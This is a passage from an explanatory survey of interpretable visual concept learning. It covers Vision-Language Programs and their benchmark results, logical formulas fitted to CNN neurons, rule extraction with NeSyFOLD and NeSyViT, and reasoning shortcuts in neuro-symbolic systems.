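|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 57.4 | 70.9 | +17.2 | +8.3 | +6.7 | +9.5 | +26.1 |
| InternVL3-14B | 61.5 | 68.3 | +7.4 | +2.2 | +1.4 | -1.7 | +25.0 |
| Kimi-VL | 58.5 | 65.5 | +9.6 | +0.8 | +6.1 | -7.8 | +26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.1 | 69.5 | +3.6 | -3.3 | -0.5 | +7.3 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 63.4 | 68.9 | +5.5 | -2.2 | +2.5 | +5.2 | +16.1 |

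Vision-Language Programs raise every model's average score over direct prompting, by 5.5 to 13.5 points. Direct prompting scores higher in five of the 25 individual comparisons, including two on COCOLogic and two on Bongard-OpenWorld.

Much of the average gain comes from CLEVR-Hans3, where direct prompting did no better than guessing. Without that dataset, InternVL3-8B still gains 10.4 points, but the other four models gain only 1.8 to 2.8. CLEVR-Hans3 has just three tasks and 60 query images, yet it counts as much towards the average as Bongard-OpenWorld with its 200 tasks. Part of CLEVR-Hans3 also contains deliberately misleading correlations, and Wüst's team took their query images from that part, so a program that exploited one of those correlations could still score well.

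At the other extreme, the best VLP score on Bongard-RWR was 58.3%, where guessing gives 50%. Many of the programs for that dataset must therefore describe the intended concepts poorly, even if they are easy to read.

The improvement seems to come from the search itself. In another test, the models received the lists from `get_objects` and `get_actions` instead of the images and had to state a rule themselves. Their average scores were between 55.9% and 61.5%, no better than with images. This is a stronger result for programs than Pix2Code's, where much of the advantage disappeared once the neural baseline also received object lists.

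The gains were smaller with GPT-5. Prompted directly at high reasoning effort, it scored 78.5% on COCOLogic and 65.0% on CLEVR-Hans3. VLP scored 81.8% and 68.3% with a version of GPT-5 that does no extended reasoning, and 84.3% and 70.0% with GPT-5 at low effort. These figures come from single runs, and on CLEVR-Hans3 the difference between 65.0% and 68.3% is two images out of 60. The saving in computation is clearer, since VLP with the non-reasoning version used about a seventh as many tokens on COCOLogic as GPT-5 at high effort.

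### Newer models and harder negatives

Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues (2026) retested VLP in *COCOLogic-V2*, using newer models and ten rules about photographs. Each rule had eight positive and 16 negative examples, and most of the negatives were near misses. For example, a near miss for "exactly two of bottle, cup and pizza" contains only one of the three, or all of them. The researchers selected the images by hand to make sure the relevant objects were clearly visible and the labels were correct.

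VLP with Gemma 4, an open model from Google, scored 72.3%, against 65.4% for Gemma 4 with direct prompting. Larger models with direct prompting did about as well as VLP. GPT-5.5 scored 68.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 75.5%, and the last two scores varied by more than two points between runs. The program search still improved Gemma 4's score, but not beyond those of the best directly prompted models. Steinmann and colleagues did not run VLP with the larger models, so it is unknown whether those models would gain as much as Gemma 4 did.

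They also gave the search more help than before, with 300 seconds per task and a new function that counts how many of several statements are true. That function suits rules such as "exactly two of bottle, cup and pizza" particularly well. As with Pix2Code's counting primitives, part of the score comes from people knowing what kinds of rules to expect.

### A program for "round" and a program for "holding"

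One Bongard-RWR task has the concept "round objects". The positive images show things such as doughnuts, coins, clocks and wheels, and the negatives show croissants, notebooks and cases of money. With direct prompting, Qwen3-VL came up with a rule about abundance and surplus and labelled both query images positive. With VLP, the same model led to this program, which labelled both correctly:

```
(exists_property (get_objects IMG) round)
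```

Given a new photograph of a clock on a table, `get_objects` might return `[[clock, round], [table, wooden]]`. `exists_property` finds "round" in the first entry, so the program returns true. If the list were `[[notebook, red], [table, wooden]]`, the program would return false. In English, the program means "some object is round".

The second program comes from a Bongard-HOI task with the concept "carry surfboard". The negative images show people surfing, or standing near a surfboard without carrying it. With 12 and with 20 examples, InternVL3-14B led to this program:

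```
(exists_action (get_actions IMG) holding)
```

For a person carrying a surfboard, `get_actions` might return `[[holding, person, surfboard]]`, which makes the program return true, while for a surfer it might return `[[surfing, person, surfboard]]`, which makes the program return false. But the program also returns true for `[[holding, person, umbrella]]`, because it never checks what the person is holding. According to the main text of *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, the program covers 96% of the 20 examples, while according to the supplement it classifies all of them correctly. Either way, adding a check for the surfboard would gain little or no accuracy on these examples. A reader who knows the intended concept can immediately see that the check is missing.

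With 100 examples, the search found a more specific program:

```
(or (exists_action_with_object (get_actions IMG) holding surfboard)
    (exists_action_with_object (get_actions IMG) standing surfboard))
```

This version rejects the umbrella, but it can now accept someone who is just standing beside a surfboard, one of the situations the negative images are meant to exclude. InternVL3-8B's program is closer to the concept because it uses "walking" instead of "standing". Across three datasets, VLP's accuracy rose as the number of examples increased from 20 to 100, while the accuracy of direct prompting stayed flat or fell.

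Direct prompting also produces a readable rule. For the surfboard task with 20 images, InternVL3-14B described an activity that "involves walking with or actively surfing on a surfboard". This description is as easy to read as the program, but it is wrong. The model is also not guaranteed to follow it when labeling new images, whereas VLP labels images by running the rule it displays.

Even recent models are much better at recognising a rule than at stating it. *RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026) tested GPT-6-Sol on new Bongard-style problems. On the main test set, the model chose the correct rule from a list in 68.8% of problems, but stated it correctly in its own words in only 21.3%. On problems that combine two rules, the figures were 84.1% and 5.3%. A small language model graded the answers against the intended rule, so some answers marked wrong may be other rules that also fit the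 images. Even so, the gap is too large to treat a model's own statement as a reliable account of what it has recognised.

### What the word "round" means in a program

The logic of a VLP is completely transparent, since anyone can follow how `exists_property` gets from the list to the answer. In the program, however, "round" is only a string that is either in the list or not. "Some object is round" therefore means that this vision-language model, given this image and this vocabulary, wrote "round" next to at least one object.

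The code doesn't show whether an oval plate or a coin seen from the side counts as round. The only way to find out is to run the model on such images. If someone replaces Qwen3-VL with another model, the program's text stays the same but its answers may change. They may also change between runs of the same model, because the main experiments sampled the model's output at random.

The instructions to the model also affect what a program means. The prompt for `get_objects`, printed in the supplement to *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, includes an example with a table and a cup. Both objects are visible and in the vocabulary, but the model should return an empty list because neither has any of the listed properties. If the model follows this example, `exists_object` returns false for "cup" even though a cup is in plain view. Yet an illustration in the main paper lists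 a birthday cake without any property. A reader who sees only the program would not know that objects without listed properties might be left out.

People had defined Pix2Code's symbols, so they could measure how often its extractor was wrong. Wüst's team measured whether VLP's lists were correctly formatted and whether the vocabulary contained the right words, but not how often `get_objects` was right about an image.

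*COCOLogic-V2* comes closest to such a measurement. When Steinmann and colleagues gave VLP the dataset's own object labels instead of lists from Gemma 4, its score rose from 72.3% to 89.2%. On positive images alone, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 88.4%. With correct labels, the search finds better programs, and those programs then run on better lists. Most of VLP's errors on this dataset therefore come from mistakes in the object lists rather than from the programs' logic.

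Similar evidence comes from concept bottleneck models, networks that first predict human-readable attributes of an image and then base their answer on those predictions. People used to label the attributes for training, but some newer versions use labels from a vision-language model instead. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of labels on three datasets. The model's labels sometimes differed considerably from the experts', even though the experts had chosen the words. Systems trained on the model's labels could also answer correctly using poor attributes, so good accuracy is weak evidence that the words mean what they seem to mean.

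An alternative is to define the words in code. In Langenfeld and colleagues' Bongard solver, a program for "elongated" can measure how close a shape is to a circle and compare the result with a threshold. The language model proposes a range for the threshold, and an optimiser tries 15 values to find one that fits the training drawings, so a reader can see exactly where "elongated" begins. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, such programs did better than reasoning in words on spatial puzzles (79.2% against 74.4%) but worse on conceptual ones (85.8% against 90.4%). Geometric properties are well suited to definition in code, but nobody knows how to write a short formula for an object category such as "surfboard".

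### Missing sizes, broken lists and wrong labels

The most common failures that Wüst's team describes are in the lists. On CLEVR-Hans3, where size is part of the rules, InternVL3-8B put "small" and "large" in the vocabulary but often left them out when describing individual images, so the search could not find the correct rule. The researchers suggest that size is hard to report because it is relative to the other objects.

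Kimi-VL sometimes produced malformed lists, repeating the same items without closing the list. About 13% of its lists on COCOLogic and 27% of its action lists on Bongard-RWR were unreadable. The system repairs such lists automatically, but the repaired versions contain less information and may include things that are not in the image. The program then runs as usual, and its text does not show that the input was damaged.

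In other cases the vocabulary lacked a word that the rule needed. Wüst's team used GPT-4o to judge how often this happened and found it most often on Bongard-RWR, which also had the lowest scores.

Wüst's team partly attribute VLP's weak results on Bongard-OpenWorld to labelling errors in the dataset. In the task "wooden floor living room", two of the positive examples show a dining area and a staircase. In "gift box pink ribbon", both query images have white ribbons. The team argue that direct prompting is less affected by such errors because it produces loose rules, whereas a program that fits a wrong label fails on new images.

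This is plausible for mistakes in the support set, but mistakes in the query images should hurt both methods alike. Wüst's team describe four faulty tasks out of 200 and say there are more, but they do not count them or rerun the test with corrected labels. InternVL3-8B still gained 8.3 points on the same dataset despite the mistakes.

### Editing the vocabulary and tracing errors

Because the vocabulary and functions are explicit, a person can change them. Wüst's team dealt with the missing sizes by adding four functions that query the model directly, for example about whether the image contains a cube that is large compared with the other objects. InternVL3-14B, which had averaged 73.3% on CLEVR-Hans3, then reached 96%. The model could evidently judge size already, but its output had omitted size when it was prompted for everything at once.

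The second edit removed words from the vocabulary. For the rule "a small metal cube and a small metal sphere", Qwen3-VL's vocabulary led to the shortcut "red object XOR not gold metallic cylinder". `xor` is true when exactly one of its two parts is true, so this program accepts an image if a red object and a gold metal cylinder are both present or both absent. It fits all but one of the 20 support images. The program is hard to understand at a glance, but anyone can see that it mentions red and gold but not cubes or spheres. After Wüst's team deleted "red" and "gold", accuracy rose by 13.3 points.

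This deletion does less damage than the similar one in Pix2Code, which left the library unable to express half of the training concepts directly. VLP generates a new vocabulary for each task, so "red" remains available for the next one. The person making the edit still has to know that colour is irrelevant.

A model can also supply functions. VLP had failed on two of Bongard's original puzzles whose solution is "triangle above circle", because its language could not express position. Given the language and ten of the drawings, GPT-5 proposed functions such as `above` and `below`, and with these VLP solved both puzzles. Adding functions this way makes the system more flexible, but the meaning of `above` now depends on the question GPT-5 wrote and on how another model answers it.

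Wüst's team accept that errors of perception limit the method, but reply that VLP, unlike an ordinary vision-language model, lets users trace errors to individual images. If the program for "round" rejects a photograph of a clock, the user can check the model's list for that photograph. If "round" is missing, the model's description is at fault, and if it is there, the fault lies in how the program uses it. This is an advantage over a bare yes or no, and checking the lists for 12 or 20 support images takes little time. But users are unlikely to look unless they already suspect a mistake, and the list doesn't show why the model left the word out.

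## Logical rules extracted from networks that are already trained

Most image classifiers, unlike Pix2Code and VLP, contain no readable rule, so researchers have to fit one after training. Some fit a logical formula to a single neuron, while others replace the last layers of a network with a set of rules.

### A formula for a single neuron

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides many small pattern detectors across an image. Each detector, or neuron, outputs a map of numbers called activations, which are high where the image matches its pattern.

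In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) looked for logical formulas that match these maps. They examined the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes such as bathrooms and streets. They used photographs whose pixels carry labels from a set of 1,105, such as "water", "staircase" or "blue". A formula combines these labels with AND, OR and NOT. For example, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" is true at any pixel of water or river that isn't blue.

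Mu and Andreas count a neuron as active at a pixel if its activation there is among the highest 0.5% it produces on all the photographs. They then score a formula by its intersection over union (IoU) with the neuron:

```
IoU = (pixels where the neuron is active AND the formula is true)
      / (pixels where the neuron is active OR the formula is true)
```

Suppose a neuron is active at 100 pixels, the formula "water" is true at 120, and 60 pixels are in both groups. The two groups cover 100 + 120 - 60 = 160 pixels, so the IoU is 60/160 = 0.375. A perfect match would have an IoU of 1. If 40 of the water pixels where the neuron is inactive are blue, and none of the 60 shared pixels are, then "water AND NOT blue" is true at only 80 pixels and the IoU rises to 60/120 = 0.5.

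There are far too many formulas to score them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. They scored each label on its own and kept the best ten. They then extended each of these with every other label, scored the results, kept the best ten again, and continued until the formulas reached a maximum length.

The average best score rose from 0.059 with one label per neuron to 0.099 with up to ten. One neuron's best single label was "bullring", which scored 0.05. Its best ten-label formula, which scored 0.17, includes baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excludes football fields. The neuron seems to respond to sports grounds in general, so "bullring" alone would have been misleading. Some increase in the scores was to be expected, because a search that allows ten labels still considers the shorter formulas.

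A score of 0.099 is low. If the formula and the neuron cover equally many pixels, the formula is true at only about 18% of the pixels where the neuron is active. The score also excludes activations outside the top 0.5%, although the network's later layers use those too.

Mu and Andreas suggest that the unexplained part could come from noisy activations, mistakes by the neuron or missing labels. One neuron's best short formula is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, which the dataset doesn't label.

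They also inspected the formulas of 128 randomly chosen neurons, and judged 69% to be meaningful combinations and 31% to include unrelated things. These judgments measure how plausible the formulas are, but not how well they match the neurons.

### Provably best formulas, and freely chosen labels

Low scores might mean that beam search misses better formulas. At each step it keeps only the best few candidates, so it can discard one that would have led to a better formula later. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) developed the first search guaranteed to find the best formula under the usual restrictions. The formula may use each label only once, it grows by one label at a time, and its connectives are OR, AND and AND NOT. In practice, they limited formulas to three labels.

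Their algorithm calculates the highest and lowest scores that each partial formula's extensions could reach. If the highest is below a score that some other formula is sure to reach, the algorithm discards the partial formula and all its extensions. On a ResNet with 1,198 labels, the search took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly as long as ordinary beam search.

Beam search had missed the best formula for 9% of neurons in ResNet, and for 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet, two other image classifiers. Among the neurons for which the two searches disagreed, the best formulas raised the average score only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet. La Rosa and Gilpin follow earlier work in treating a neuron as uninterpretable if its score is below 0.04, so even the best formulas in the DenseNet group average just above that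 threshold. Beam search is therefore not the main reason for low scores for formulas of this length.

Formulas with similar scores can differ greatly in meaning. For one neuron, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", which scored 0.036. The best formula, "(white AND table) OR sink", scored 0.040 and, unlike the first, accepts a sink of any colour.

Two formulas can also have exactly the same score. For another neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The first formula implies that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, and the second implies that it responds to them. The dataset contains no ball pit in a dining room, so choosing between the formulas means deciding how to describe a case that the data doesn't test.

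Missing labels are a separate problem. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaces the human annotations with regions marked by a segmentation model, which can outline whatever a user names, so a user could add "vertical rails". But a mistake by the segmentation model can now change the formula, much as a wrong object list can change a VLP program.

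### NeSyFOLD: rules in place of the last layers

A network's answer depends on many neurons together, so a formula for one neuron doesn't explain how the network reaches it. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) extracts rules for the whole decision. It starts with VGG16, a widely used CNN, trained to classify scenes or traffic signs. It keeps the convolutional layers and replaces all the later layers with a set of rules.

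The first step is to turn the neurons in the last convolutional layer into true-or-false statements, called predicates. For each image, Padalkar and colleagues reduce a neuron's activation map to a single number for its overall strength, then compare this number with a threshold:

```
threshold = 0.6 × mean strength + 0.7 × standard deviation
```

The mean and standard deviation come from all the training images. If they are 10 and 5, the threshold is 9.5. An image with a strength of 9.6 and one with a strength of 30 both get a 1, while an image with 9.4 gets a 0. The rules therefore can't use the difference between 9.6 and 30, which was available to the original network.

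The result is a table with one row per image and one column per neuron. An algorithm called FOLD-SE-M learns rules from this table. It adds conditions that cover images of one class while excluding the others, then learns exceptions for the images it has wrongly covered. A finished rule might be:

```
target(X, 'bathroom') :- not bed(X), bathtub(X), not ab1(X).
```

Under this rule, image X is a bathroom if the "bed" neuron is inactive, the "bathtub" neuron is active, and exception `ab1`, which has its own rule, does not apply. The system tries the rules from top to bottom and uses the first that applies.

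The algorithm originally names predicates by number. To find a word for a neuron, Padalkar and colleagues take the ten images that activate it most and use human annotations to see which objects lie in the active regions. They call their measure IoU, but it divides the shared pixels by the active region alone. In the earlier example, it would give 60/100 = 0.6 instead of 0.375. A label that covers the whole image, such as "wall" in a close-up of a wall, would score 1 wherever the neuron was active.

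The names also come from only ten images, while the predicate is true for every image above the threshold. If several labels score almost equally well, the name includes all of them, as in "cabinets1_door1". When Padalkar and colleagues checked the names on test images, they counted a name as correct if even one of its objects was visible in the active region, which makes longer names more likely to pass.

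### What the rules lose

The table below compares the original CNN with the rules. Accuracy and fidelity are in percent, and size is the total number of conditions in the rules. The last three columns show a second version, for which Padalkar and colleagues retrained the CNN so that each class depends on only a few neurons.

| Test | CNN accuracy | Rules: accuracy | Rules: fidelity | Rules: size | Retrained: accuracy | Retrained: fidelity | Retrained: size |
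|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 97 | 92 | 93 | 28 | 92 | 93 | 12 |
| The same and kitchen | 94 | 84 | 85 | 49 | 86 | 87 | 16 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 96 | 92 | 94 | 26 | 91 | 92 | 7 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 89 | 79 | 83 | 60 | 78 | 82 | 23 |
| Five kinds of room | 85 | 64 | 67 | 131 | 67 | 70 | 30 |
| Ten kinds of room | 70 | 42 | 46 | 131 | 44 | 49 | 65 |
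| 43 traffic signs | 98 | 75 | 75 | 418 | 85 | 85 | 99 |

The CNN averages 90% over the seven tests, and the first set of rules averages 75%. NeSyFOLD still improves on ERIC, an earlier system of the same kind, whose rules averaged 72% and were almost twice as long.

The loss grows with the number of room types. With ten room types, the rules and the CNN agree on fewer than half of the images, so the rules don't explain that CNN's decisions. They still explain the combined system of convolutional layers and rules, because the rules are its classifier, as in Pix2Code. But that system is much less accurate than the original CNN.

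Even the high fidelity figures are less impressive than they look, because two accurate classifiers agree on most images anyway. On bathrooms and bedrooms, the CNN misclassifies three images in 100 and the rules misclassify eight. If they never made the same mistake, they would disagree on 11 images, so fidelity could not be below 89%. The measured 93% implies that they share roughly two mistakes per 100 images. These shared mistakes are some evidence of a connection between the rules and the CNN, but both use the same convolutional layers, so both can misclassify an image that those layers represent poorly.

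The CNN classifies 98% of the traffic signs correctly, so the rules' fidelity to it is almost the same as their accuracy. Given that accuracy, their fidelity had to lie between 73% and 77%. When a network is nearly perfect, any other accurate classifier will have high fidelity to it, even if it works very differently.

### Training the network to suit the rules

In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) attribute the lost accuracy mainly to ordinary training, which doesn't prepare neurons for being reduced to 0 or 1. They therefore choose a few neurons for each class and train the network to push those towards 1 on images of that class and the other neurons towards 0. Compared with the retrained version of NeSyFOLD, accuracy improved by 9% on average and the rules became 53% shorter.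 Accuracy was still about 3% below that of the original CNN.

Vision transformers, which now dominate image recognition, are harder to turn into rules than CNNs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) says CNNs are easier because they are modular, with individual neurons that naturally detect local patterns. A transformer lets every patch of an image influence every other patch and spreads information across many neurons.

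In *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) present NeSyViT, a system that replaces the transformer's final layer with 128 new neurons. It trains the network to produce similar activation patterns for images of the same class, keep every activation close to 0 or 1, and activate few neurons at once. FOLD-SE-M then learns rules from these activations.

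| Test | Plain transformer accuracy | NeSyViT accuracy | Number of rules | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 99 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| The same and kitchen | 98 | 99 | 3 | 3 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 97 | 99 | 3 | 3 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 91 | 98 | 5 | 5 |
| Five kinds of room | 90 | 98 | 5 | 5 |
| Ten kinds of room | 76 | 94 | 10 | 14 |
| 43 traffic signs | 99 | 98 | 43 | 51 |

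On average, NeSyViT gains about five points over the plain transformer, whereas NeSyFOLD loses more than ten against its CNN. The gain probably comes from the new training objectives, since the rules use only the network's outputs converted to 0 or 1. Comparing NeSyViT with the same retrained network with an ordinary final layer would settle this.

Padalkar and Gupta do not report fidelity, but the rules cannot closely describe the plain transformer. With ten kinds of room, one system is right 94% of the time and the other 76%, so they must disagree on at least 18% of the images. NeSyViT is better understood as a new classifier whose last step is readable.

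It is unclear how much that last step explains. Almost every test needs about one rule per class, and most rules have a single condition. The training objectives use the class labels to make the network represent images of the same class similarly, so a neuron can become a detector for "bedroom" as a whole. The rule "it is a bedroom if neuron 106 is active" is then short because the network has already classified the image. Rule size is a fair measure of how easy the rules are to read, but it doesn't measure how much of the decision process they contain.

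In simplified form, the three rules for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens are:

```
1. bedroom   if  bed1
2. bathroom  if  not water_cooler1_tray1_refrigerator1_range1
3. kitchen   if  refrigerator2
```

The system uses the first rule that applies, so it classifies an image as a bathroom if the image shows no bed and none of the listed kitchen objects. This works because the test contains only three kinds of room. The same rule would classify a photograph of a beach as a bathroom.

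The names are less reliable than the logic, and Padalkar and Gupta concede that some names can mislead. They find that the neuron behind `bed1` responds to beds, but the other two neurons respond to mixed features.

### Changing the network instead of observing it

Even a fidelity of 100% would not show which neurons the network uses. Suppose the extracted rule is "bedroom if the bed neuron is active", but the later layers of the network respond only to a pillow neuron. If 50 of 100 test photographs show bedrooms and activate both neurons, and the other 50 show bathrooms and activate neither, the rule and the network agree on all 100.

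An intervention can show that the rule and the network depend on different neurons. If a researcher sets the pillow neuron to zero in the 50 bedroom photographs, the network changes its answer to "bathroom" but the rule still returns "bedroom", and fidelity falls to 50%. Setting the bed neuron to zero instead changes the rule's answer but not the network's.

NeSyFOLD is vulnerable to this problem. FOLD-SE-M chooses neurons because they help to separate the classes in its table, without using the weights of the layers that the rules replace. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta measured fidelity on ordinary test images and did not compare the effects of switching neurons off. Replacing the last layers with rules is also an intervention, as when Hayes and colleagues replaced attention heads, and the resulting loss of accuracy shows that the rules are an incomplete substitute. But even rules that preserve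 accuracy can rely on different neurons from the layers they replace.

In an image network studied by Mu and Andreas, one neuron that contributes strongly to the answer "swimming hole" has the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". When they coloured the water in a photograph blue, the network's answer changed to "grotto", as expected from the formula. They also edited the input to a network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. One of its neurons responds to the word "nobody", with a comparatively high IoU of 0.465. When they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network wrongly classified the sentence as contradicting "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen".

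*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a 2021 survey, criticises Mu and Andreas for not validating their method. These edits partly answer that criticism, since the formulas helped them find changes that affect the network. But colouring water blue changes many neurons at once. The same edit also misled several other networks, which Mu and Andreas take as a sign of bias in the training data. The edit is therefore better evidence of what such networks have learned from the data than of this neuron's role. Mu and Andreas themselves warn against treating the formulas as causal proof.

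In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use the network's own weights. In the models they study, each feature is the activation of one neuron, and the final layer scores each class by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding the results. For a given image, VisionLogic ranks the features by how much they add to the winning class's score. It then includes them one at a time in that order, with the rest set to zero, until the network gives its original answer.

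Very few features were typically enough, with a median of one for a ResNet, three and seven for two transformers, and four for ConvNeXt, a more recent CNN. Many other features were active without being selected. In one ConvNeXt class, a feature was active in 93.0% of the images but selected in only 9.3%. A rule learner given only whether each feature is active might well choose this feature, because it is a reliable sign of the class.

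However, a feature that is left out may still add to the score, because the selection stops as soon as the answer is right. The test shows that the selected features are sufficient for the answer, not that the network needs them.

VisionLogic uses a second intervention to find what a feature responds to. It blurs a region of the image and checks whether the feature falls below its threshold. If not, it blurs more regions until the feature switches off or the search fails. This is better evidence for naming a feature than overlap with a labelled region, because it shows that the feature depends on the blurred content. One ResNet feature depended on fox ears in some images and church tops in others, so neither name alone would be correct.

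Geng and colleagues acknowledge that blurring the ears may switch off a feature because the partly blurred photograph is unlike the images the network learned from, rather than because the ears are gone.

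## Right answers from wrong symbols or wrong programs

Even when a concept program does the classifying itself, it can give correct answers and still be a bad explanation. Its symbols may respond to the wrong things in images, or its rule may be wrong but happen to give the right answer.

### An extractor that swaps 0 and 1

A reasoning shortcut occurs when a system reaches correct answers through symbols with the wrong meanings. The problem affects neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a neural network with logical rules or a program. In the simplest design, people write the program in advance, and a network learns to extract the program's inputs from images. The training data contain images and final answers, but no labels for the symbols in between.

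Suppose each example is a pair of handwritten digits, a and b, each either 0 or 1. The label is a XOR b, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. The program computes XOR correctly, but the extractor has learned to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. The last two columns of the table show the result of reusing this extractor in a program for a AND b, which should return 1 only if both digits are 1.

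| Digits in the images | Extractor's output | XOR: correct | XOR: program | AND: correct | AND: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The program's symbol "1" responds to zeros, but the program still labels every XOR example correctly, and a reader who checks it will find nothing wrong. The fault appears only with AND, where the program mislabels both pairs of equal digits.

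More data would not help here, although it would have helped the network that told stars from moons by their position. Even if the training data include all four combinations, any number of times and with no labelling errors, the swapped extractor still fits them perfectly. If the network's starting weights favour neither meaning, it is as likely to learn the swapped one as the intended one.

### When a shortcut exists

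The central result of *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) is that shortcuts are optima of the training objective, so no other network could score better in training than one that takes a shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) builds on this result to define a shortcut as an extractor that fits the training labels as well as possible without recovering the true symbols.

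Marconato and colleagues now define shortcuts through a mapping, α, from the true values of the symbols to the values that the extractor reports. (They call the symbols "concepts", a word that elsewhere in this subject means the whole rule.) If g stands for a combination of true values, such as "0, 1", the definition is:

```
α is a reasoning shortcut if
  1. α(g) differs from g for at least one g
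  2. the extractor is able to learn α
  3. program(α(g)) = program(g) for every g in the training data
```

The swap meets all three conditions for XOR, and so do other mappings. If one network processes both images together, it can map each of the four combinations to any of the four, which gives 4<sup>4</sup> = 256 mappings. A mapping preserves the labels if it sends each combination to one with the same XOR. Every combination has two such options, so 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 mappings preserve the labels, and 15 of them are shortcuts.

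In general, if M combinations lead to the same answer, they contribute a factor of M<sup>M</sup> to the count. Applying this to AND as well gives the following numbers of shortcuts:

| Training labels | Network reads both images together | Same network reads each image separately |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | 15 | 1 |
| AND | 26 | 0 |
| XOR and AND | 3 | 0 |

Reading the inputs separately helps because the network can then learn only four mappings: the correct one, one that swaps 0 and 1, "always 0" and "always 1". The last two would make every XOR label 0, so the swap is the only wrong mapping that fits the XOR labels. It doesn't fit the AND labels.

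The count therefore depends on the program and on what the extractor can learn. It also depends on the training data. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the program adds two digits and the training set has only two pairs, 4 and 5 with the sum 9, and 3 and 2 with the sum 5. An extractor that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. Adding the pair 5 and 5, with the sum 10, to the training set forces the extractor to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4 as well. Also adding 5 and 3, with the sum 8, forces it to read 3 and 2 correctly.

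The last factor is the training objective. Rewarding something in addition to correct answers, such as redrawing the image from the symbols, rules out some mappings that would otherwise fit.

Programs with few possible answers are especially prone to shortcuts. In a simplified version of the earlier driving example, the car may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. The other seven of the eight combinations all mean "stop". An unrestricted extractor can mistake any of these seven for any other without changing the answer, which gives 7<sup>7</sup> - 1 = 823,542 shortcuts. One of them is the familiar confusion of pedestrians with red lights, where the system would explain stopping for a pedestrian by a red light that isn't there.

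For many common designs, if no such mapping exists and the system fits all the labels, its symbols must be correct, at least with unlimited data and images that clearly determine the symbols. But counting these mappings is hard. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Checking only whether two values could be swapped can miss a shortcut that rotates three or more values.

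A practical substitute is rsbench, a suite that Bortolotti and colleagues released in 2024. It provides arithmetic, logic and driving tasks for measuring the quality of learned symbols, and a tool, countrss, that estimates the number of shortcuts before any training. The estimate assumes that the extractor processes each object separately. According to Marconato and colleagues, experiments with the suite found shortcuts in various tasks, including driving. Their review of earlier experiments also suggests that systems trained in the ordinary way often take shortcuts, although nobody knows how common this is in real applications.

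*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes failures in which a symbol has the wrong meaning from those in which a system satisfies a rule trivially. For example, an extractor that never reports anything as cyan satisfies the rule "if an object is cyan, it is metal" without having learned what cyan is.

### Ruling shortcuts out, and what it costs

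The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols. In the XOR task, if the network reads each digit separately and treats all images of the same digit alike, one labelled digit rules out the swap. Larger tasks can need many more labels. A flexible network that takes the whole image as input may learn the labelled combinations and still misread the others, so in the worst case people would have to label every combination.

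One way to reduce the labelling needed is to give the network a few labelled examples of each symbol and train it to classify new images by their similarity to these. Andolfi and Giunchiglia showed in 2025 that one labelled example per symbol can reduce the number of shortcuts as much as full labelling does. This holds only if the network represents images of different symbols as clearly separate groups, which is plausible for digits but harder to ensure for pedestrians in traffic.

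Training on several tasks at once requires more final answers but no labels for the symbols. The choice of tasks matters, as the two addition pairs show. If the system must also say whether the first digit is larger than the second, the earlier shortcut still gets 4 and 5 right but fails on 3 and 2, because it reads 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. However, another wrong reading, with 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1, gives correct answers on both tasks.

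Marconato and colleagues recommend multiplication instead and mistakenly state that addition and multiplication together leave only the intended reading. Neither operation depends on the order of the digits, so an extractor that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 still gets both sums and both products right. Using all three tasks does exclude every shortcut for these four digits. If specialists can overlook a shortcut in a two-example data set, inspection alone is unlikely to find all of them in a realistic one.

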